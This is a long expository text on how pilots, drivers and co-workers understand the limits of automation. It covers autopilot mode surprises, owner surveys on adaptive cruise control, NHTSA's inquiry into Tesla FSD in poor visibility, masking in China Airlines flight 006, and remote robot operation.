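The same paper describes an attempt to find the minimum a pilot must know about the Airbus A340's autopilot. Seven Airbus instructors and test pilots rated how important it was to know each condition in 268 mode-change scenarios, from 1 (not at all important) to 4 (very important). Conditions that averaged at least 2.5 stayed in the model. To engage both autopilots, for example, pilots needed to know about the approach mode and the speed limits, but not about the limits on pitch and bank. The experts agreed about some transitions and differed widely about others. They relied on difficult cases they could remember, so their ratings may have left out rare conditions for much the same reason pilots do.

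Automated searches are limited by the model they examine. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu explain in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that formal verification proves properties of a suitably scaled model of a system. If the engineers leave an input out of that model, the search cannot find surprises that depend on that input.

More recently, Barshi and colleagues applied this way of thinking to the Boeing 737 MAX. Their diagram of its trim system contains a rule much like the one for altitude hold:

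pulling back stops the nose-down trim = (column pulled back) AND NOT (MCAS active)

Barshi and colleagues call this apparent non-determinism because the result is predictable to the designers but not to a pilot who cannot tell whether MCAS is active. The Lion Air crew had never learned of the condition, so routine did not cause them to overlook it. Barshi and colleagues argue that drawing such a diagram during design could expose the problem early enough to add a mode display, an alert or training.

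### Do flight hours help?

In the simulator experiment, experience clearly helped with only three tasks. The first was predicting the effect of an excessive climb rate. The second was programming a temporary descent to avoid traffic, which all 14 experienced pilots managed but five of the six newcomers could not describe. The third was using the flight computer to follow a radio course away from a beacon, which all the newcomers and half of the experienced pilots had trouble with.

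Experienced pilots also less often forgot to activate a mode. But five of the 14 experienced pilots and three of the six newcomers selected approach mode without first lowering the selected altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. The experiment included only six newcomers, so it could have missed moderate benefits of experience.

Mauro and colleagues gave a larger sample, 202 airline pilots, written descriptions of automation surprises and asked for possible causes. Of the questionnaires, 178 were usable. All the pilots received the takeoff scenario, and each of the other scenarios went to half of them.

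| What surprised the pilot | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|
| After a sharp turn, the aircraft overshot the runway's radio beam | 83% |
| The aircraft kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude during capture | 49% |
| The aircraft did not turn immediately after takeoff | 48% |
| The aircraft did not join the approach to a new runway | 29% |
| The aircraft missed altitude restrictions on a programmed descent | 21% |

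The captains had flown an average of 10,854 hours and the first officers 2,418, but neither rank nor hours predicted how well pilots explained the surprises. Years of flying, recent hours, experience with automation and the source of their automation training made no significant difference either. Yet the captains rated the flight management system as more predictable and easier to understand than the first officers did. The pattern is similar to that of the hospital staff who worked with a robot, whose confidence grew faster than their accuracy, although this study of pilots compared different people instead of following the same ones over time.

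The type of problem mattered much more. Mauro and colleagues point out that a pilot flying by hand can also overshoot a radio beam, for the same reasons. The delayed turn after takeoff has no equivalent in manual flying, because it depends on a minimum altitude that most aircraft don't display or let the crew change. The two hardest scenarios involved data and calculations hidden inside the flight computer. Pilots seem to do best when the automation faces the same constraints they would, much as people guess a robot's senses from their own. However, the comparison rests on only five scenarios, which also differed in other ways.

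Pilots who found the flight management system more predictable gave better written explanations, but a system naturally seems more predictable to someone who already understands it. Mauro and colleagues measured pilots' opinions of the system and the quality of their explanations. They did not measure conceptual knowledge or flying, so the results do not show, as is sometimes claimed, that conceptual understanding predicts performance better than flight hours do. The results are good evidence that more hours do not reliably fill the gaps, but only indirect evidence that teaching concepts would.

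Both research teams nevertheless favour teaching how the automation works as well as which buttons to press. Sarter and Woods recommend that this teaching continue after pilots qualify, with chances to explore unusual situations safely. Mauro and colleagues note that airline training has sometimes done the opposite, dealing with complexity by teaching a small set of procedures and discouraging pilots from using anything else. Pilots who follow those procedures will seldom encounter the conditions the training left out.

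## What drivers know about the limits of driver-assistance systems

Airline pilots must qualify on each type of aircraft, and many still do not know every condition that affects its automation. A car buyer can start using driver assistance on the day of delivery without training. Partial automation (Level 2 on the industry's scale) steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to act. About 28% of vehicles newly registered worldwide in 2024 had it, according to *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026).

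### What radar and cameras miss

A car's radar uses radio echoes to measure how far away objects are and how fast they are approaching. A stopped truck, a road sign and a bridge all approach a moving car at the same speed, and many car radars locate objects too coarsely to tell which of them is in the lane. Designers have often made the software ignore echoes from stationary objects so that the car doesn't brake for every bridge. The 7 mph threshold in Toyota's laser system has the same effect.

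A camera can identify a stopped truck by its appearance only if the software has learned what such a truck looks like from that angle and in that light. In August 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Teslas that had hit stopped emergency vehicles while using Autopilot, the company's older partial automation system. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the inquiry began with 11 crashes at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones. Tesla's later recall addressed drivers' misuse of Autopilot, so it does not show how much the sensors contributed to the crashes.

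A sensor that points straight ahead can lose the vehicle in front on a curve, as the Toyota's laser does. A wide-angle camera may keep that vehicle in view, but the software still has to work out whether it is in the same lane. Neither sensor can detect what is beyond the crest of a hill.

Direct sunlight can overload part of a camera's sensor, leaving a white patch with no detail in the image. Fog, smoke and dust scatter light and reduce contrast, and distant objects fade first. Radio waves are much longer than light waves, so they pass through fog and dust with little loss, although heavy rain can weaken them.

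Tesla stopped using radar in 2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, as saying at the time that the cameras had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, and that cameras made sense because people drive with their eyes. That comparison is weak in fog, when people see badly too.

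Radar-based cruise control may track a moving car through fog but ignore a stopped one, while a camera-based system may do the reverse.

### What owners know about adaptive cruise control

*Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) summarises five earlier surveys, by Jenness and colleagues, Dickie and Boyle, Larsson, McDonald and colleagues, and DeGuzman and Donmez. All five covered adaptive cruise control (ACC), but they counted different things.

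| Survey | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jenness and colleagues (2008) | Owners unaware of some critical limitations | 72% |
| Dickie and Boyle (2009) | Owners aware of the three limitations in the survey | 42% |
| Larsson (2012) | Volvo XC60 owners unaware that ACC has difficulty in curves and roundabouts | About 30% of 130 |
| McDonald and colleagues (2016) | US respondents who answered questions about ACC correctly | 17% |
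| DeGuzman and Donmez (2021) | Owners with misperceptions, for example that ACC has no difficulty on curvy roads or with stationary vehicles | 47% |

The 72% comes from a postal survey in NHTSA's *Use of Advanced In-Vehicle Technology by Young and Older Early Adopters* (2008). The researchers mailed questionnaires to 10,000 owners of vehicles that came with ACC as standard or as an option. Half went to people aged 65 or older. Only 1,659 people replied, and 370 of them had ACC. The result therefore describes early buyers, many of them elderly, who chose to reply.

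The drop from 72% to 47% does not show that owners had learned more by 2021. A driver who answers "don't know" may count as unaware in one survey but not as mistaken in another, because not knowing about a limit is different from holding a false belief about it. The cars had also changed.

The share of drivers who appear unaware also depends on how many limits a survey covers. Suppose that drivers have a 75% chance of knowing about each of three limits, and that knowing one makes them no more likely to know the others. Then 25% of drivers will be unaware of any given limit, but 58% (1 − 0.75³) will be unaware of at least one. Larsson's 30% and the 58% of owners who fell short in Dickie and Boyle's survey could therefore reflect similar levels of knowledge. The gap between 25% and 58% would be smaller in practice, because people who know one limit are probably more likely to know the others.

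Moeckli and colleagues asked drivers about a stopped vehicle. A question about one specific hazard like this is easier to interpret because the answer shows which mistake the driver would make.

Huang and colleagues' own survey is the most recent of the group and covers newer functions, such as automatic lane changing. They asked 287 users in China, nearly half of them Tesla owners, how far they agreed with 49 statements about what their system could and could not do. Average scores were 68 for ACC functions, 62 for the system's limitations, and 56 for both lane centring and the newer functions. Scores on the limitations ranged from 15 to 92. The users rated their familiarity with driver assistance at 8.2 out of 10, based on questions about their experience, how early they had adopted it and how easily they learned it.

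Only 27 users (9%) fell into the group with a relatively strong understanding of ACC and lane centring. This percentage isn't comparable with the earlier ones, because the statistical method grouped people by how similar their answers were rather than by a pass mark. The sample was also 91% male, with an average age of 30.

Other research that Huang and colleagues review links knowledge of these limits to behaviour. In a driving simulator, people with a strong mental model of ACC responded faster when it failed to detect an object ahead. Dickie and Boyle found that owners who were unaware or unsure of the limits were more willing to use ACC in situations it could not handle. Another study found that drivers who did not know the limits of ACC and lane centring watched the road less. Careful drivers may be more likely to read the manual, so these links do not prove that knowledge alone changes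 how people drive.

### Does meeting a limit help?

Drivers might learn a system's limits by encountering them. Nkusi and colleagues tested this in two simulator studies at the Technical University of Munich. The participants, who had never used partial automation in a city, each drove the same 25-minute urban commute five times over about a week and a half.

The simulated car steered, braked and responded to traffic lights and pedestrians. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel, but a gaze monitor warned them if they looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds in any 30-second period.

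In the first study, with 22 drivers, the automation handled everything until late in the fifth drive. In the second, with 23 different drivers, it reached a limit five times per drive. Some limits were always in the same place, such as two left turns across a two-lane junction. Others depended on conditions, such as heavy rain or a postal van blocking part of the lane. Each time, a message and a sound prompted the driver to take over, and the automation switched off four seconds later.

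About 19 minutes into the last drive, the automation failed without warning for both groups. A construction barrier blocked the lane, with a 10 km/h sign 50 metres before it. The automation did not respond to either and still indicated that it was active. At 30 km/h, a driver had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

| | No announced limits | Announced limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
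| Average trust score over the five drives | 3.54 | 3.21 |
| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had encountered announced limits reacted sooner (p = 0.039). A randomly chosen driver from this group would have about a 67% chance of reacting before a randomly chosen driver from the other group (plausible range 51% to 84%). The difference in close calls, 8 of 22 against 4 of 23, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19, Fisher's exact test).

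Nkusi and colleagues had considered that encountering limits might either remind drivers that the system cannot handle everything or teach them to wait for a warning. Drivers who had encountered limits reacted faster, which favours the first possibility, but most of them still passed the sign before they intervened.

The researchers also conclude that encountering limits calibrates drivers' trust, but their data on this are less convincing. The group that would encounter limits already trusted the system significantly less before its first drive, so the limits cannot have caused that initial difference. The researchers ran the studies months apart and did not assign people to groups at random. Trust before each drive rose over the five sessions in the two groups combined, and the pattern of change did not differ significantly between them.

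The evidence on monitoring is mixed too. Both groups spent about 20% of the time looking away from the road. The group with limits looked at the instrument cluster more often, which Nkusi and colleagues interpret as better monitoring. But those drivers may have been checking for the next takeover message, and during the final failure the display showed nothing wrong. Long glances away from the road seemed less common among them, but the researchers did not test that difference statistically.

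Practice may explain the faster reactions. By the time of the failure, drivers in the second study had taken control more than 20 times in response to prompts from the system. Nobody tested whether they could say what the system detected, so they may have become quicker at taking over without learning anything about its sensors. More of them also drove every day (35%, compared with 14%). The experiment supports the modest claim that drivers who regularly have to take over respond sooner to a failure they have not been warned about.

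Reliable automation provides little of this practice. Nkusi and colleagues point out that drivers will encounter fewer announced limits as systems improve, so they will be less prepared for a rare failure. They also cite four-week field trials on limited-access roads, in which drivers became more likely over time to be distracted and to take their hands off the wheel. In another study, of a more highly automated system, trust rose over five days even though the drivers had to take over in an emergency, so one such event apparently does not always make people more cautious.

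### What owners think the car "sees"

On real roads, no experimenter arranges for drivers to encounter a system's limits or explains those limits afterwards. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 US owners, 12 of them with Teslas, who had driven their cars for at least six months. The owners had formed what the researchers call folk theories, which are informal explanations that people base on experience and use to predict what a system will do.

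Two owners explained their cars' behavior by constraints that human drivers share. One, whose car tried to stop at the crest of a hill, thought the car could not see the road beyond. This explanation is plausible, and easy to reach because a driver cannot see over the crest either. The other attributed poor performance in fog to the system's reliance on light.

Owners had to guess more when forming theories about recognition software. One owner's car had swerved around a deer but driven straight through large boxes and potholes. Perry and Ammari describe this as a theory about size, but the boxes were large, so the kind of object seems to explain the difference better. Another owner took that view, saying the car would not "avoid anything that does not look like a cone".

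Even this theory goes further than the evidence, because the software may have detected the box and classified it as harmless. In that case, the driver has learned something about a decision rule but little about the sensors. If the software failed to detect the box, the driver should expect it to miss similar objects.

Some drivers explained the system's behavior by attributing human weaknesses to it. One owner, whose car stopped among crowds and traffic, thought it was sensing too many things at once. Another, who had driven long empty stretches of Montana and North Dakota, concluded that the system needed a steady supply of input to keep working. Perry and Ammari call this theory technically imprecise. Drivers who accepted it might relax in moderate traffic, where the supposed problem would not arise, even if the real cause was something else, such as worn lane markings.

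Drivers with a wrong or incomplete theory of the system can still make safe decisions. One owner avoided using the system near a crowded boardwalk. Another drove through a construction site where the painted line ran under a concrete barrier, and concluded that drivers who see this should take control. That rule is useful because drivers can see from their seat when it applies and know what to do, even if they don't understand how the software follows lines.

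Perry and Ammari did not compare the owners' theories with the cars' software, so the interviews show how owners reason but not how often they are right. They recruited people through social media and at charging stations, so the participants may be keener on the technology than most owners. The participants had few ways to check their theories. Only one shared her Tesla's data logs with the researchers, which she obtained under a right that California gives its residents, and she had never looked at them before.

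Software updates can also make a correct belief obsolete. One car used to jerk at the gravel road leading to its owner's home. The owner repeatedly pressed a button that sent recordings to the manufacturer, and eventually an update improved how the car handled the road. He could not tell whether his recordings had led to the improvement.

The owners disagreed about how much they could rely on the car to hand back control in time. One said that hers had only ever done so when it lacked the input it needed. Another feared that the system would switch off just before an accident. The first owner's confidence is justified only if the software can detect when its input has become inadequate.

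### When the sensing range shrinks during a drive

Glare, fog and dust can reduce a camera's range within seconds, so a driver's mental model of the system can be accurate at the start of a journey and wrong before the end. The driver can usually see the fog, but not whether it has cut the distance at which the software recognises a car from, say, 150 metres to 100 or to 30.

Some driver-assistance systems monitor the quality of their camera images. This is difficult because the software has to distinguish a clear image of an empty road from a washed-out image in which a vehicle has disappeared. Haze normally leaves traces, such as low contrast, so the image often contains evidence that the camera's view is impaired. Designers then have to decide how much evidence should trigger a warning, setting the threshold low enough to alert drivers in time but not so low that they may learn to ignore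 the alerts.

A driver travelling at 100 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 90 metres to stop. If the warning comes one second before impact, the obstacle is 28 metres away and the car hits it before the driver brakes.

NHTSA is investigating whether this kind of late warning is a defect in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is partial automation despite its name. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) in October 2024 after four crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026, the agency was instead describing it as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

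NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) sets out what the agency had found when its preliminary evaluation ended on 18 March 2026. Tesla's FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla introduced a system to detect degraded visibility when it began phasing out radar in 2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

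On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. The agency also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related. The vehicle figure includes cars that had the software, whether or not they have shown the fault. The crash figure may be an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently.

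Investigators cannot determine how often the warnings fail from nine crashes among so many vehicles. They would also need to know how often drivers using FSD encountered fog or glare, and how often the system warned them in time. The crashes are better evidence of how the warnings can fail. If the detector and the driving software misinterpret the same poor image, the driver loses both the automation's protection and the warning.

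#### Tesla's response

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time.

In April 2025 Tesla made a stronger public claim, that a technique called direct photon counting eliminated the loss of camera performance in glare. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports Tesla's published collision statistics, in which its cars travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million when people drove them manually with active safety features. These figures combine all driving conditions, so drivers who switch FSD off in fog would improve its average without making it any safer in fog.

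On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests for information, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene. It asked Tesla at what distances FSD detects and classifies objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, and which kinds of reduced visibility the system cannot recognise.

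Several of NHTSA's requests concern what drivers are led to believe. One asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A quieter alert might annoy drivers less when visibility is only slightly reduced, but it would also be easier to miss, especially for a driver already having trouble seeing the road.

NHTSA also listed 15 examples of public statements and asked Tesla whether each was accurate. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla wrote that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. Tesla does state in a footnote on its website that drivers must actively supervise FSD and that it does not make the car autonomous, but the footnote does not mention that glare may stop the cameras from detecting the car in front.

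In the letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its own assessment of how well customers' expectations match what FSD can do in poor visibility. Researchers tried to answer the same question for ACC with the owner surveys, and Tesla may have data that outside researchers lack. NHTSA also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone, but the letter does not disclose what it says.

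Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about the radar document, driver alerts and the individual crashes. An engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek (2026). In October 2026, Digital Trends still listed the inquiry at the engineering analysis stage and reported no recall from it.

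## When the system reaches the limit of what it can move or control

When a camera loses a car in fog, the automation has nothing to respond to. In other cases, the automation detects the problem correctly but cannot respond strongly enough. The operator may not notice, because a response that is slightly too weak can look sufficient.

### How automation hides a growing problem

Masking occurs when automation compensates for a disturbance so well that the operator cannot see it. Let d be the size of the disturbance, u the automation's correction and e the effect that remains for the operator to see:

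e = d − u, where u cannot exceed a limit, u_max

While the disturbance d is below the limit of what the automation can correct, the error e stays at zero, so the platform looks normal even as the correction u grows. Once u reaches its limit, the part of d beyond that limit appears as error. If the operator then switches the automation off, u drops to zero and all of d takes effect at once.

Suppose a system can counter at most 20 units of a disturbance that grows by 5 units a minute. For four minutes the operator sees nothing unusual. After five minutes the visible effect is 5 units, but an operator who takes over then has to counter all 25. The problem is usually worse in a moving vehicle because the effects accumulate. For example, an aircraft with an uncorrected rolling force tilts further every second.

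The operator could detect the problem earlier by watching the correction (u) instead of its result (e). This is possible on many aircraft because the control wheel turns as the autopilot steers.

### China Airlines flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles with 274 people on board. Its No. 4 engine, the outer one on the right wing, failed to speed up with the others after a routine thrust adjustment, and about a minute and a half later it stopped producing power. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses flight recorder data to trace what followed.

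With more thrust on the left than on the right, the nose tends to swing right and the right wing tends to drop. Pilots counter this mainly with the rudder, the movable surface on the tail fin. The autopilot could not use the rudder. It could move only the ailerons and spoilers, the surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft, and only as far as a pilot would by turning the control wheel about 23 degrees. This limit applied to the autopilot and not to the aircraft, since the captain later turned the wheel by as much as 59 degrees.

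| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the autopilot's limit) | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | About 23° left | Wings level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, autopilot disconnected | 64° right |

The autopilot's correction also made the aircraft slip sideways, which added drag and slowed it further. The force from a control surface varies roughly with the square of airspeed, so a given deflection produces about a fifth less force at 225 knots than at 250. The autopilot therefore had to turn the control wheel further and further to hold the same attitude.

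For the first two and a half minutes, the captain's main attitude indicator showed the wings level or tilted very slightly left. The heading changed by only about 4 degrees. The only signs of trouble were the falling airspeed and the control wheel, which was turning further and further left. The captain did not have hands on the wheel and did not regularly check it.

The captain was worried about the airspeed, so at about 10:14:30 the captain took the autopilot out of altitude hold and used it to lower the nose, then disconnected it to lower the nose faster. By then the right wing was pointing steeply down. Over the next three or four seconds the control wheel returned to the centre, which removed the autopilot's correction. The aircraft rolled onto its back and all the way round, with its nose as much as 68 degrees down, and lost over 10,000 feet in 33 seconds.

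The captain and first officer saw the horizon lines spin on their attitude displays but did not believe the displays, although both of them and the standby showed the same thing. The NTSB concluded that both pilots were disoriented. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of cloud and he could see the horizon. The forces on the aircraft had torn off parts of the tail, but only two people were seriously hurt.

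#### How much did the autopilot hide?

The NTSB found that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". That is clearly true up to 10:13:58, but the attitude display then showed a growing bank to the right for 52 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. The captain missed this while watching the airspeed indicator beside the attitude display. The NTSB therefore gave the captain's preoccupation and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

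It is also unclear whether the captain misunderstood the autopilot. The NTSB wrote that a pilot with so much 747 experience should have known that the autopilot did not use the rudder. The captain had never had an engine fail in flight but had dealt with engine failures on 11 simulator training flights. Under the procedure in Boeing's training manual, pilots were to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred before disengaging the autopilot. The captain may have forgotten this, or known it and not thought of it. A pilot who had it in mind would have had a reason to look at the wheel.

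The same engine had lost thrust at high altitude on two flights in the days before, and both crews had restarted it at a lower altitude and carried on. A crew does not normally need to respond instantly to an engine failure in cruise.

The timing of the handover mattered more than the size of the correction. Disconnecting the autopilot at 10:13:10 would have removed about 20 degrees of left wheel while the aircraft was nearly level, in clear air above the cloud. The captain disconnected it a hundred seconds later, which removed the same 20 degrees when the aircraft was in a 64-degree bank. Woods and Sarter list a late or "bumpy" transfer of control among the conditions that turn a minor problem into an accident. One comment they heard from airline training managers was that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off".

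### How hard adaptive cruise control brakes

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) has a similar limit by design. Aldugom, Izen and colleagues (2025) write in *How Does Adaptive Cruise Control Use Impact Driver Behaviors, Mental Models* that the industry has presented ACC to drivers as a convenience system and not a safety system.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Adaptive cruise control systems* (2018) takes the same approach. A full-speed-range system attempts to stop behind a vehicle it is already tracking, but only "within its limited deceleration capabilities". It need not react to stationary objects, or to anything moving at less than 1 m/s or a tenth of the car's own speed, whichever is greater. At 100 km/h, for example, it need not react to a vehicle moving at just under 10 km/h. Under the standard, ACC is meant for free-flowing traffic, and the full-speed-range version for congestion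 as well, but the definition of free-flowing traffic excludes emergency braking.

#### A shortfall that starts small

In *Toward overtrust-free advanced driver assistance systems*, Itoh tested what drivers do when the vehicle ahead brakes harder than ACC can. The simulated system could brake at up to 0.25 g, less than the Toyota's 0.3 g. In the critical trials, the lead vehicle braked from 100 km/h at 0.35 g until it stopped.

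The difference is hard to see at first. Suppose the gap is 40 metres and both vehicles start braking together. After two seconds the gap is still 38 metres, and the driver can feel the car braking firmly. After about eight seconds the lead vehicle has stopped, and the car is 8 metres behind it, still travelling at 29 km/h. If the driver then waits one more second before braking, an ordinary car cannot stop in time.

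Twelve drivers took part over four days. Itoh told them that the system's braking had a limit but not what the limit was, and the system gave no alert when braking reached that limit. The drivers experienced many gentle stops, which ACC could handle, and fewer hard ones. In 84 trials with hard braking there were three crashes, each involving a different driver. Video showed that these drivers were awake and looking ahead.

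Itoh attributes such crashes to a ripple effect, in which confidence gained from mild braking spreads to harder braking that the driver has never seen the system handle. Itoh defines trust as excessive if the driver expects the system to handle any situation that its designers did not intend it to handle, even if the system has never failed.

By this definition, a driver can trust a system completely without overtrusting it. Suppose ACC always works when only mild braking is needed but fails one time in ten near its limit of 0.25 g, so that it succeeds 98% of the time overall. A driver who expects it to handle braking only up to 0.2 g, and is certain that it will, has a trust level of 100%. Itoh does not count this as overtrust, because the driver expects only what the system has done reliably.

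The ripple effect is plausible, but the crashes alone do not establish it. Drivers avoided a collision in 81 of the 84 trials, and a driver who braked in time may have known that the system would fall short or may just have been careful. The drivers who crashed may have expected the system to brake hard enough, or may have realised too late that it would not. Itoh deliberately left out the alert so that drivers would not merely react to it, but many real systems, including the Toyota's, have one.

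Drivers can come to rely on an alert as well. In *Deceleration Meter for Enhancing Driver Situation Awareness and Understanding of Functional Limit*, Itoh (2008) had already proposed a meter that displays the strongest deceleration of the last several seconds. A driver who looked at it after a fairly sharp slowdown could see how close the system had come to its limit. The meter displays u, as defined above, which the driver of an ordinary car must guess from the feel of the brakes.

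### When the automation takes the controls back

Operators may also underestimate what automation can do. For example, if a pilot abandons a takeoff below 64 knots and lets go of the thrust levers, the Boeing 737-300's autothrottle pushes them forward again.

Javaux traces this to a change of mode at 64 knots. Above that speed, in THR HOLD mode, pulling the levers back to idle disengages the autothrottle. Below it, in N1 mode, the autothrottle stays engaged unless the pilot first switches it off on a control panel, so pulling the levers back only works against it.

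This adds to the pilot's work when a quick reaction is needed, because the pilot has to notice the speed, compare it with 64 knots and choose between two sequences of actions. The danger is fairly small, because a slow aircraft near the start of its takeoff run usually has plenty of runway left. Turkish Airlines flight 1951 had no such margin, because it was below 500 feet when the autothrottle pulled the levers back after a pilot had pushed them forward.

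Cars have a milder version of the problem. In Itoh's simulator, pressing the brake pedal switched ACC off. *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* (Eom and Lee, 2015) describes how pressing the accelerator puts a typical system into a temporary "override" state. When the driver releases the accelerator, the car may brake to restore its gap. Eom and Lee add that common display designs group this state with normal ACC operation under a single "active" mode. A driver could not tell from the displayed mode whether the driver or the ACC was controlling the speed.

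### Strong and silent automation

The pilots Woods and Sarter interviewed in the 1990s described cockpit automation as strong, sometimes silent, and difficult to direct when time was short. Dekker and Woods have since developed this description into a general argument.

Automation acts on a model of the world but cannot check whether that model is accurate. When the model doesn't match the world, the automation does what would have been right in the situation the model describes. Someone then has to notice the mistake and step in, which is hard if the automation has a lot of authority, gives little feedback about what it is doing, and is difficult to redirect. Dekker and Woods consider such mismatches unavoidable, so they want designers to plan for them from the start instead of fixing the cause of each accident after it happens.

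They also reject the defence that the automation "didn't fail" because its software did what the designers specified. They count the sensors and the means by which people can intervene as part of the system. Those means also have limits. On the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, the pilots could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air on the tail, and switching the electric trim back on also reactivated MCAS. Woods (2025) extends the argument to AI agents, warning that the consequences of misbehaviour grow as people give more authority to more capable software.

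Flight 006 fits only part of this account. The autopilot was silent, but its problem was too little authority. If it had controlled the rudder, it could probably have kept the wings level. More authority would still have left the risk of masking. A higher u_max lets the automation cope with larger disturbances, but it also lets a larger disturbance build up before any sign of it appears, and the operator must handle all of it when the automation disconnects. Feedback about the correction therefore matters more as authority increases.

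Researchers who study operators in nuclear plants have replied that they largely agree with the analysis, including its criticism of narrow system boundaries, but they object that "strong" and "silent" are vivid descriptions that are hard to turn into experiments. They prefer to catalogue specific failure mechanisms, such as automation that hides a failing component, and reproduce them in simulators, where researchers have seldom studied them.

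This criticism is fair, but masking at a control limit seems quite testable. Experimenters could vary how much authority the automation has and whether operators can see how much of it is in use, then measure how soon operators intervene. Itoh's experiment is close to this design, but it used only one braking limit and had no comparison group with a display.

### What a robot arm can reach and lift

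People who work beside a robot arm face the same difficulty, because how much the arm can lift depends on its posture. To hold a load, the shoulder motor must supply a torque (turning force) equal to the load's weight multiplied by its horizontal distance from the shoulder. A 2 kg box held 30 centimetres out needs about 6 newton-metres, and the same box held 80 centimetres out needs about 16. If the motor has 12 newton-metres to spare after supporting the arm itself, it can hold the box at 30 centimetres but not at 80.

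A co-worker who has seen the arm lift the box ten times close to the arm's base may well expect it to lift the box at full stretch too, much as Itoh's drivers may have extended their trust from gentle to hard braking. The co-worker may also see no sign that the limit is near, because the controller raises the torque as the box moves outwards. The movement can look as smooth at 55 centimetres as at 40, even though the motor runs out of torque at about 61.

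A robot could try to show through its movement that it has reached a limit. In Han and Yanco's experiment, people misread the Baxter robot's gestures, which suggests that simple gestures are not enough. A reach that stops short looks much the same whether the arm is too short, the robot has misjudged the distance or it is waiting for permission.

To show that it cannot do something, a robot has to make clear both what it is trying to do and what is stopping it. A failed lift may be easier to understand than a failed reach, because a hand gripping a box that does not move shows both the attempt and the obstacle. Even then, an observer could not tell whether the box was too heavy for the arm or fixed to the table.

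## Supervising a system through its own sensors

A co-worker who sees a robot arm fail to lift a box can push the box to find out whether it is fixed to the table. An operator in another building usually has only what the robot's own sensors transmit. Puscas (2022) points out in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a remote operator's sensory connection with the machine runs through its interface.

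In the notation used earlier, the platform's software works with r(s(x)), where s is the raw sensor and r is the recognition step. A remote operator sees some selection of both:

operator's view = g(s(x), r(s(x)))

Here g stands for the choice of cameras, the transmission and the display. If two situations produce the same raw data, neither the system nor the remote operator can tell them apart. A driver in the car can look through the windscreen and notice a truck that the sensors have missed, but a remote driver cannot.

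An operator can still do better than the software when two things produce different sensor data but the software classifies them as the same. For example, someone watching video may recognise a person whom the software has registered only as an unknown object. An operator who sees only the software's conclusion, such as a symbol on a screen, loses this advantage. The staff who supervised a driverless car in San Francisco in 2023 received video, while the crew of a missile battery in Kuwait in 2003 received a symbol.

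### The keyhole effect

People who steer a robot by its front camera often have trouble understanding what is around it. Researchers call this the keyhole effect, and according to *Overcoming the Keyhole in Human-Robot Coordination*, practitioners compare it to looking through a soda straw. Sándor, Cross and Chang, in *Human-Robot Interaction*, list more collisions, missed features and lower speed as likely results. Slowing down is partly sensible, because an operator who sees less of the surroundings needs more time to react.

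A wider view helps, but the operator also has to manage the cameras. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026) breaks this work into steps. The operator judges whether the current view is good enough, switches if it is not, works out the scene again from the new viewpoint, and then goes back to driving or inspecting. Participants could also move the robot by walking on a treadmill, which could make remote operation feel better but did not make up for a camera that was demanding to control.

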